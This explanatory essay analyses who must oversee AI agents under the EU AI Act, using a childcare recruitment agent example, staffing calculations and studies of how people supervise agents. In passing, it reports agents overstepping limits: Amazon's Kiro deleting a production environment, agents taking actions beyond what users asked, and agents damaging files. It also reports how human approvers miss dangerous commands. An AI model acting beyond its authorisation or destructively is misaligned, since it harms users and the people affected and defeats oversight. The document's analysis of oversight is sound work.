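# Who counts as the human overseer of an AI agent: provider, deployer or user

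## The oversight role and the parties who might hold it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does, judges whether it should continue, and can intervene or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires this oversight for some systems. Its rules suit an organisation that uses a system for a defined job and assigns trained staff to oversee it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are often used in other settings. A parent can use an agent on a phone to search for a nanny, an office worker can use one that the employer never approved, and one company's agent can pass work to another company's. In those cases, it is much less clear who should oversee the agent, or whether that person could intervene if they saw a problem.

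### Agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools, accounts or other systems. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a system that breaks its goal into smaller tasks, calls outside software to carry them out, proceeds without needing approval for each step, changes things outside itself (by sending an email or making a payment, for example), and adjusts its plan to the results. They identify the use of outside tools as the critical difference from a language model on its own. A person can check a chatbot's draft email and decide not to send it, but an agent may have already sent its emails by the time anyone checks its report.

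The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's official position, given in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* on its help site for the Act, is that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Nannini and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate, since a law that regulates systems by what they do needs no rewriting each time the architecture changes. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies in principle but argue that it falls short in practice, with gaps in five areas, including oversight.

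Several parties stand around any one agent, and the Act gives some of them a legal role and others none.

| Party | What it does | Position under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Develops the general-purpose model on which the agent runs | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, with its own chapter of duties |
| Agent provider | Builds the finished agent and offers it under its own name | Provider of the AI system |
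| Platform | Hosts or distributes the agent, or gives it access to accounts | No role of its own; an app store may count as a distributor |
| Deployer | Uses the agent under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity | Deployer |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | No separate role; may or may not be the deployer |
| Affected person | Bears the consequences of what the agent does | Within the Act's scope if located in the EU, with no oversight duties |

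A company that sells an agent running on its own model is both model provider and agent provider. Nannini and colleagues point out that when the model comes from someone else, there are two regulated objects, the model and the agent, and possibly two companies with different obligations. The user and the deployer can also be different parties. When a recruiter types a request, the recruiter is the user and the recruiter's employer is the deployer.

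### One screening agent in three hands

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose agent that works through its customers' email and calendar accounts, and a customer asks the agent to find a childcare worker. The agent reads the applications, ranks the applicants, exchanges messages with the most promising, books interviews and sends rejections to the rest. It calls a background-check company's agent to check an applicant's history and uses the answer in its ranking.

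In the three versions of the case, the customer is a childcare agency that has bought the agent for its recruitment team, a parent hiring a nanny, or an agency employee who, facing a long queue of applications, uses a private account without telling anyone. The software does the same things each time, and a good applicant faces much the same risk of unfair rejection, but the people who could notice and correct that rejection differ a good deal.

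### What an overseer needs

The overseer is the natural person who has both the job of watching an agent and the ability to do it. A statute or an employer can assign the job. The ability depends on having information about what the agent is doing, the competence to judge it, the authority to overrule the agent, time to act before harm occurs, and a working way to stop the agent.

The companies that run the software tend to hold most of the information. If a parent uses an agent to screen job applicants and it runs on the provider's servers, the provider can log every step, while the parent sees only the summary the app displays. The background-check company sees the enquiry it receives but may not know how the ranking uses its answer. An applicant may be the only person who knows that the agent has misread a gap in their CV, but has no access to the system.

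A competent overseer knows both how agents fail and the job at hand, but one party rarely has both kinds of knowledge. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while agent providers and deployers better understand the setting of use. Even an expert can find an agent hard to judge, because its abilities are so uneven that a sample of sensible decisions reveals little about the rest. The paper describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock to what employees wanted, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave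 away a games console and ordered live fish.

Authority belongs to whoever is entitled to decide whom to hire. The agency's recruiter has it if the agency has granted it, and the parent has it without needing anyone's permission. The agent provider can suspend an account but has no authority to put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist. The employee with the private account can override every step the agent takes but does not have the agency's permission to use the agent there.

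Time is the scarcest of the five. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents can work at superhuman speed and scale, and that several may interact while a person is still reading. Some actions also can't be reversed by halting the agent afterwards. In December 2025, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service.

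The usual emergency tools also have weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent working in unfamiliar situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent a rejection or completed a payment. A stop must also cover any processes the agent has started, since halting the screening agent does not by itself cancel an enquiry already under way at the background-check company.

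The parent has the authority and knows the child, while the agent provider has most of the information and perhaps the more reliable way to stop the agent. The parties can combine these advantages, as when a recruiter asks the provider's support desk what the agent has been doing, but this takes time. Closer oversight also has a drawback. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone. A parent who had to approve every message would gain little from having the agent write them.

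Liability determines who pays for harm, while an oversight duty determines who must be in a position to prevent it. A company can be liable for an agent that none of its staff could have stopped in time, and harm can occur even when a person oversees an agent carefully. EU law largely separates the two. The AI Act sets duties that public authorities enforce, including through fines, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for defective products. Liability is still useful evidence of whom the law expects to take care, but it is a poor guide to who is able to. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software providers shifting risk management onto end-users, and warn that this can weaken risk management when different parties hold responsibility and practical control. A contract can make a user bear the loss without improving the user's ability to monitor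 the agent.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act splits oversight between the provider, which makes a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, whose amended text is reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider therefore supplies most of the information and the means of stopping the system, and the deployer supplies a competent person with the power to use them. Neither article specifies how quickly that person must be able to act.

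Lawyers can disagree about how closely the provider's and deployer's duties are linked. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to put them into practice. They find this strange because deployers are closest to what the system actually does. But deployers must follow the instructions for use, those instructions must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". On that reading, deployers must implement the measures but can choose how. This argument seems persuasive for a simple measure such as a second signature, but weaker for elaborate monitoring that the instructions describe only in general terms.

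Neither article applies to model providers. A voluntary code of practice for the most capable models lists loss of control among the risks providers must assess, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that it includes no specific means of controlling agents, such as a model-level emergency stop. They add that an agent provider needs detailed knowledge of the model's behaviour to meet Article 14, and that the Act's disclosure rules are unlikely to provide enough of it.

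The Act leaves the choice of overseer to the deployer, so the arrangement depends on there being a deployer. The childcare agency is clearly one. The parent most likely is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. In the parent's case, the provider would still have to design the agent so that a person could oversee it, but nobody would have a duty to assign someone to do so. The employee with the private account is harder to classify, because the work is professional but the agency never chose the tool.

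### When an agent counts as high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an outside conformity assessment before sale, as some machinery and medical devices must. A system is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

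The list's recruitment entry covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as its example. Nannini and colleagues describe a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections, nearly the same work as in the childcare case, and class it as high-risk. Most agents in their survey share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but their legal treatment depends on what they do and to whom. Those that write code or draft sales messages mainly trigger transparency rules and other legislation.

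Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. An agent that ranks nannies by their apparent reliability very likely does this. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter would not exempt the agent either, since the law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it cannot change a system's intended purpose.

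Whether a general-purpose agent meets the threshold is uncertain, because classification depends on intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. Unlike a company that sells dedicated recruitment software, a company that sells an agent for any task has declared no particular purpose, and customers decide how to use the agent later, when they write their prompts.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place the burden of excluding high-risk uses on the provider. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes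 the use it disclaims. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) set out a different argument, that the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose assistant because the user determines what it does.

The wording of the Act favours the Commission's reading, since the definition refers to the provider's intention and the provider's own documents. Article 25 gives some support to the opposing view. Under it, a deployer or other third party that changes the purpose of an ordinary system, so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the provider's obligations. On the Commission's reading, if the childcare agency's AI agent was broadly marketed with no consistent exclusions, it should have come with oversight tools suited to screening applicants. If the provider effectively excluded recruitment, the agency may become the provider by using the agent for it anyway, and would then have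 a duty to design for oversight in a product it did not build. The guidelines are still a non-binding draft, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

The Act does not require an overseer to watch or stop an agent below the threshold. Its bans on manipulation still apply to every agent, and its transparency rules apply to agents that deal with people or generate content. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that lawmakers softened in 2026.

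### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

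The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says compliance is more burdensome than expected because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

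As of December 2026, the staffing duties do not yet bind anyone. A childcare agency that lets an agent reject applicants without human oversight does not breach Article 26, though it may be breaking other laws. Some systems will stay outside the rules even after the start dates. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Agent providers update their products often, so whether the Act covers an existing agent may depend on how large an update must be to count as significant.

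## How an organisation staffs the oversight of an agent that runs continuously

Of the three customers, the childcare agency is the easiest to classify. It is a deployer under the AI Act, and from December 2027 it must follow the provider's instructions, assign suitable people to oversee the agent, monitor how it performs and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. The Act does not specify how many people this takes or how much of the agent's work they must review. Those two things may determine whether an agent that works through the night saves the agency any money.

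### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26(1), a deployer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure it uses a high-risk system according to the instructions for use. Article 13 lists what those instructions must contain, including the system's known limits, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the human oversight measures. The agency therefore has to turn the supplier's instructions into working procedures that specify, for example, who receives an alert and who can reverse a rejection.

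Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act does not define these terms. In recruitment, competence presumably means knowing both what makes a good childcare worker and how the agent tends to go wrong. An overseer has little authority if they must ask a manager before reinstating an applicant, and little support if they must clear a hundred alerts in a morning. In the opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who this person is, and that some companies now pay former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Article 26(2) allows contractors to fill this role because it refers to natural persons, not employees.

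Article 14(4) sets out what the provider's product must enable these people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the screening agent |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The overseer notices that rejections of applicants with foreign qualifications have doubled |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The overseer reads some low-ranked applications as well as the shortlist |
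| Interpret the output correctly | The overseer knows what a score means and which evidence produced it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The overseer puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The overseer halts the agent without leaving half-booked interviews behind |

The agency can't create these abilities alone. Training the overseer will not help much if the agent can't show why it ranked an applicant low.

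The Act sets a minimum number of people for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the system to be able to log who they were. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Recruitment has no equivalent rule, so a single overseer could be enough for a small deployment.

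Article 26(5) requires the agency, as deployer, to monitor the agent on the basis of its instructions for use. If the agency has reason to think that even using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must notify the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a run of discriminatory rejections could qualify. The agency must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, which at least gives a wrongly rejected applicant a reason to ask questions.

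The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is broader but weaker. It applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, and covers contractors as well as staff. Before the 2026 amendment, organisations had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that they must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The change makes little difference to the overseers of a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) still requires them to be competent. It matters more for the recruiters who use the agent's shortlist every day but don't oversee the agent.

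### Whether the provider's measures bind the deployer

All of this would have little effect if deployers could ignore the oversight measures that the provider specifies, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that deployers must implement them. They add that the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires only passive observation and, if risks arise, suspension. That leaves assigning competent people as the deployer's only explicit oversight duty.

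But Article 26(1) makes no exception for instructions on oversight, and two other provisions also count against their reading. Article 14(3)(b) describes some measures as appropriate "to be implemented by the deployer". Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, and the assessment must describe how they implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". Requiring deployers to describe this to a regulator would be odd if they were free to ignore the measures.

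Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the duty may require very little. Article 26(1) asks only for "appropriate" measures, and a small agency could argue that elaborate monitoring is out of proportion to its size. The duty also depends on the provider's instructions. An instruction that a trained person should review the agent's decisions regularly leaves the agency free to do very little, whereas an instruction that a person must confirm every rejection before it goes out is clear, enforceable and expensive. Providers have a reason to ask for too little, because light instructions make an agent cheaper to run, and a reason to ask for too much, because heavy ones let them blame the customer when something goes wrong. I therefore expect disputes about deployers' duties to be more about the wording of particular instructions than about Article 26 itself.

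### How many overseers the agency needs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agency runs 40 agents, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as sending a rejection or booking an interview. An automatic filter escalates 5% of these 1,200 hourly actions, or 60, to human reviewers, who need three minutes for each. The reviews take 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy three people without a pause.

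Nobody can review without a pause, so suppose that reviewers spend 70% of their time on cases and the rest on breaks, handovers and notes. Three divided by 0.7 is about 4.3, which rounds up to five posts. In general:

posts = agents × actions per hour × escalation rate × minutes per review ÷ (60 × utilisation), rounded up

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee covers perhaps 34 of them after leave, sickness and training. Covering one post around the clock therefore takes about five people, and covering five posts takes about 25. The number of staff needed depends heavily on the escalation rate.

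| Escalation rate | Reviews per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Posts | Staff for round-the-clock cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12 | 36 | 1 | 5 |
| 2% | 24 | 72 | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 60 | 180 | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 120 | 360 | 9 | 45 |
| 20% | 240 | 720 | 18 | 90 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 3,600 | 86 | 430 |

The provider's instructions can move the agency from one row to another. If a tenth of all actions are rejections and a person must confirm each rejection, the agency needs 45 staff. Applying the two-person check from biometric identification to the original 60 cases would have the same effect, because it doubles the work.

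The easiest way for the agency to reduce staffing is to switch the agents off outside office hours. Article 14 requires effective oversight only while a system is in use, and covering five posts for a 40-hour week takes about six people. The agency could also let the agents run overnight and hold escalated actions until morning. A rejection email can wait that long, but nobody would be on duty to stop a fault that the filter had missed.

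A lower escalation rate also saves money but leaves more actions unreviewed. Even at 5%, 1,140 actions an hour go ahead without review. Checking a random 2% of those would add about 23 reviews an hour and require a sixth post. The three-minute estimate is probably optimistic too if the reviewer has to read a CV, the agent's reasons and the background-check company's reply. The calculation also assumes that reviewers will recognise a bad decision when they see one.

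### How well people supervise agents

Most of the evidence on that point comes from programmers, who were early users of agents. A coding agent typically asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so its logs show how often people refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a request that follows dozens of others.

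Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The 13.6% figure warrants caution because Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated reviewer its default, and because the testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. The decline over a session is more worrying for the agency, where each of five reviewers would see about 12 cases an hour and pass the fiftieth after just over four hours.

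A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked about six percentage points more of this overreach than an automated reviewer did. The two experiments differ in length and in how common the problems were. With only 18 requests, more than a third of them bad, people had little time to get bored and good reason to stay alert. If that explains the difference, the agency's filter could help its reviewers by sending them fewer cases with a higher share of real problems.

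*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026 and not designed to be representative. Of these developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve its actions without close review. Those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70%, against 43% of the rest), even after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

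Some users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue, and some give up on approval entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do, so even a careful reader could not have judged it.

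Experienced users let a coding agent run without step-by-step approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many problems people missed, and in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring.

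People also miss errors when they do look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents on tasks, some of which contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people overlooked small but important errors when they read a detailed record of its steps. These findings are a problem for any employer that measures oversight by counting reviews or asking reviewers how sure they are.

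Recruitment may be harder to supervise than programming, because faulty code often fails a test or crashes, while the wrongful rejection of a good applicant usually goes unnoticed. The programmers, however, were trying to finish their own work while supervising, and the agency's reviewers would have no other task. Even so, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses how demanding the role is, since an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, even though most said that agents reduced their workload overall.

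### Approving, watching or setting limits in advance

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set controls beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, monitor it in real time and review the results. An organisation can combine these, but it must decide which gets most of its staff time.

Approving every action would take 86 posts in the agency's case and cause the most reviewer fatigue. The Act does not require it. Article 14(3) requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use, and none of the abilities in Article 14(4) involves consenting to each step. Individual approval still makes sense for a few serious and irreversible actions, such as rejecting an applicant because of a criminal record check.

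Watching the agent and intervening when necessary fits the wording of Articles 14(4) and 26(5) most closely, but the agents may act too fast for this to work well. If five people divided the 40 agents between them, each would watch eight agents that together took 240 actions an hour, or one every 15 seconds. At that rate they could follow totals and alerts but could not judge individual decisions, and they might notice a pattern of unfair rejections only after it had affected dozens of people.

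*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of items an hour. Reading every draft would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect confidences or maintain relations with collaborators. Under "anticipatory oversight", the person responsible first writes down the rules, constraints and values the agent must respect, and when it must hand a matter to a human. After the agent has worked within these limits, the person inspects its logs and stated reasons and revises the limits for the next round.

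For the childcare agency, the limits might forbid the agent from rejecting anyone over an employment gap, require it to escalate whenever two references conflict, and cap its rejections per hour. A senior recruiter would read a sample of decisions each week and adjust the rules. Baum and colleagues identify four points where this can fail. The person may specify the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or the later inspection may miss what went wrong.

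Yan's experiment tested a simple version of setting limits in advance. One group of participants chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them while the agent was running, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

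The categories may have been too broad to support firm rules. Three of the four covered both actions the task required and actions that exceeded it, so "never" would have blocked useful work. The participants also could not revise their rules after seeing the results, although such revision is central to what Baum and colleagues propose. An agency with trained staff and months of records should be able to write narrower rules, though the experiment suggests that people may put off the hard decisions by choosing "ask".

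Baum and colleagues describe their approach as arguably in line with Article 14. Limits alone would not be enough, because Article 14(4) requires that overseers can override the output "in any particular situation" and stop the system, and Article 26(5) requires monitoring during use. But their proposal keeps those powers and uses the limits to set when a person steps in. Under this approach, the agency could meet its duties with advance limits, a staffed queue for escalated cases, a working stop control and regular checks on what the filter let through, if the instructions do not require more. The person who writes the limits would then be exercising oversight as much as the night-shift reviewer, and should have the competence and authority that Article 26(2) requires.

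### Why the agency answers for a supplier's agent

The agency did not build the agent and cannot inspect its internal workings, and the provider may also be monitoring it. Authorities in several countries have nonetheless treated the organisation that offers an automated system to the public as responsible for what the system does. Their rules mostly concern liability rather than oversight.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It advises them to keep a human in the loop, to have someone with appropriate experience review the agent's work regularly, and to fix problems quickly, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.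 Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance applies more clearly to the childcare agency's dealings with paying parents than to its treatment of job applicants.

An employer trains its own employees, but an agent is shaped mostly by its supplier. The CMA therefore expects a business to confirm that its supplier has taken appropriate steps to train the agent. A business that does not do so may itself break the law, and the CMA suggests using its guidance in discussions with suppliers before buying.

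In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had said that a bereaved passenger could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal observed that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Although this chatbot only gave information, the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that can issue the refund itself.

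California bars a similar defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both the agency and its supplier, and it leaves other defences open. An agency sued there could still dispute causation, for example, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure or that its supplier was partly to blame. Records of what its overseers checked, and when, would help it make these arguments.

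## Why a consumer with a personal agent is usually not a deployer

The childcare agency must find, train and equip overseers because it is a deployer. A parent who gives the same agent the same task most likely has no such duty, because of Article 3(4) of the AI Act, which defines a deployer, and Article 2(10), which limits the Act's scope. The two provisions overlap heavily, and their differences matter mainly to people who mix private and business use or who build their own agents.

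### Two provisions, one exemption

Article 3(4), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is part of a personal non-professional activity. Because this exception is part of the definition, it affects every rule that mentions deployers, including some addressed to providers. Under Article 14(4), for example, a provider must supply a high-risk system "to the deployer" in a way that enables overseers to understand, override and stop it. A company that sells only to consumers could argue that it has no deployers, so Article 14(4) does not apply to it. Article 14(1) would still require that people be able to oversee its high-risk systems effectively. The argument is also of little use to a company that sells the same agent to both families and agencies, since it must build the full set of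 controls for the agencies anyway.

Article 2(10) removes duties without changing the definition of a deployer. It provides that the Act "does not apply to obligations of deployers who are natural persons" using AI in a purely personal non-professional activity. The exemption covers only individuals' duties as deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with deepfakes for a personal Christmas card. The person who makes the card need not label them, but the provider of the software must still mark them in machine-readable form.

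Read literally, Article 2(10) is redundant, because the definition of a deployer already excludes a person using AI for private purposes. The drafting history suggests that this overlap came from a compromise and was not a deliberate two-stage test. Yesiltuna (2026) compares the three institutions' drafts and shows that the Commission and the Parliament wrote the exception into their definitions, while the Council, which represents national governments, did not. The Council dealt with personal use in its rules on scope instead, and Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) reports that its text kept some transparency requirements for such use. The final Act has both the exception in the definition and the exclusion from scope, but it does not keep those requirements for personal use. The two provisions still differ in wording, because only Article 2(10)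 requires the activity to be "purely" personal.

### What disappears and what remains

If the agent counts as high-risk because its provider marketed it for any task, the agency and the parent are using the same regulated product, but only the agency has duties as a deployer.

| Task | Agency | Parent | Agent provider, in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer | Must assign a competent, trained person with authority | No duty | Must design the agent so that people can oversee and stop it |
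| Monitoring | Must monitor the agent and suspend it if it appears dangerous | No duty | Must monitor the product's performance after sale and correct faults |
| Logs | Must keep logs under its control for at least six months | No duty | Must build in logging and keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| Notice | Must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps decide about them | No duty | Must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI |
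| Explanation | Must in some cases explain the system's role in a decision | No duty | No equivalent duty |

The parent also has no duty to learn how the agent works, because the Act's AI literacy rule covers only providers and deployers. The product has oversight controls, but nobody is obliged to use them. The provider's monitoring duty only concerns the product as a whole. If the provider noticed that the agent was rejecting applicants with foreign qualifications across thousands of households, it would have to correct the fault, but it has no duty to look into one family's shortlist. The provider may still be the residual overseer, meaning the party able to watch and stop an agent when no deployer has the duty to do so.

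The disclosure duty has applied since August 2026. Under the European Commission's transparency guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. An applicant who exchanges messages with it should therefore learn that an AI is writing for a particular parent. Unlike the notice the agency must give, this disclosure does not reveal that the agent also ranked the applicants. The guidelines treat the two as different information, though a single message can contain both. Under the guidelines, the agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output. A parent should then at least know that a machine produced the background check, and so have a reason to question a surprising result.

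### Where personal use ends

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an activity is professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or is otherwise involved in a professional, business, trade, occupational or freelance activity. The guidelines are not binding and concern the Act's transparency duties, but they interpret the same definition that determines who must assign an overseer. Their examples of personal use, none of which involves hiring anyone, are deepfakes of household members, students' homework and deepfakes that private individuals post on social media.

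A parent who uses an agent to hire a nanny is probably not a deployer, because the parent gains childcare rather than income. The occupation is the nanny's, although one could argue that employing someone is itself an occupational activity, since the parent must pay wages and follow labour law. A self-employed childminder recruiting an assistant is in a different position. She is a sole trader acting professionally, so neither provision exempts her, even though she is a natural person. From December 2027 she would have to assign a competent overseer, who in a one-person business would almost have to be herself.

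Landlords are more likely to be deployers than parents are. A person who lets out a single flat receives rent every month, which seems to meet the Commission's test of regular economic benefit. Someone who lets a spare room for one summer has a better claim to be acting privately. Being a deployer may add few duties for a landlord, however, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include private tenant selection as such. The list does include evaluating people's creditworthiness, so a landlord whose agent scores applicants' finances might have to oversee the agent. A small landlord may therefore have duties towards a prospective tenant even though a parent has none towards a nanny, whose livelihood is at stake.

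Many people will use one account for both private and professional tasks. Under Article 3(4), whether a person is a deployer depends on the activity in which they use the system, so a freelance designer could be a private user when looking for a nanny on Monday and a deployer when the same agent hires a subcontractor on Tuesday. This distinction works when the tasks are separate, but it is difficult to apply when the agent runs continuously through a mailbox that holds both family and client messages, or when one task serves both purposes, such as hiring a nanny who will also answer the business telephone.

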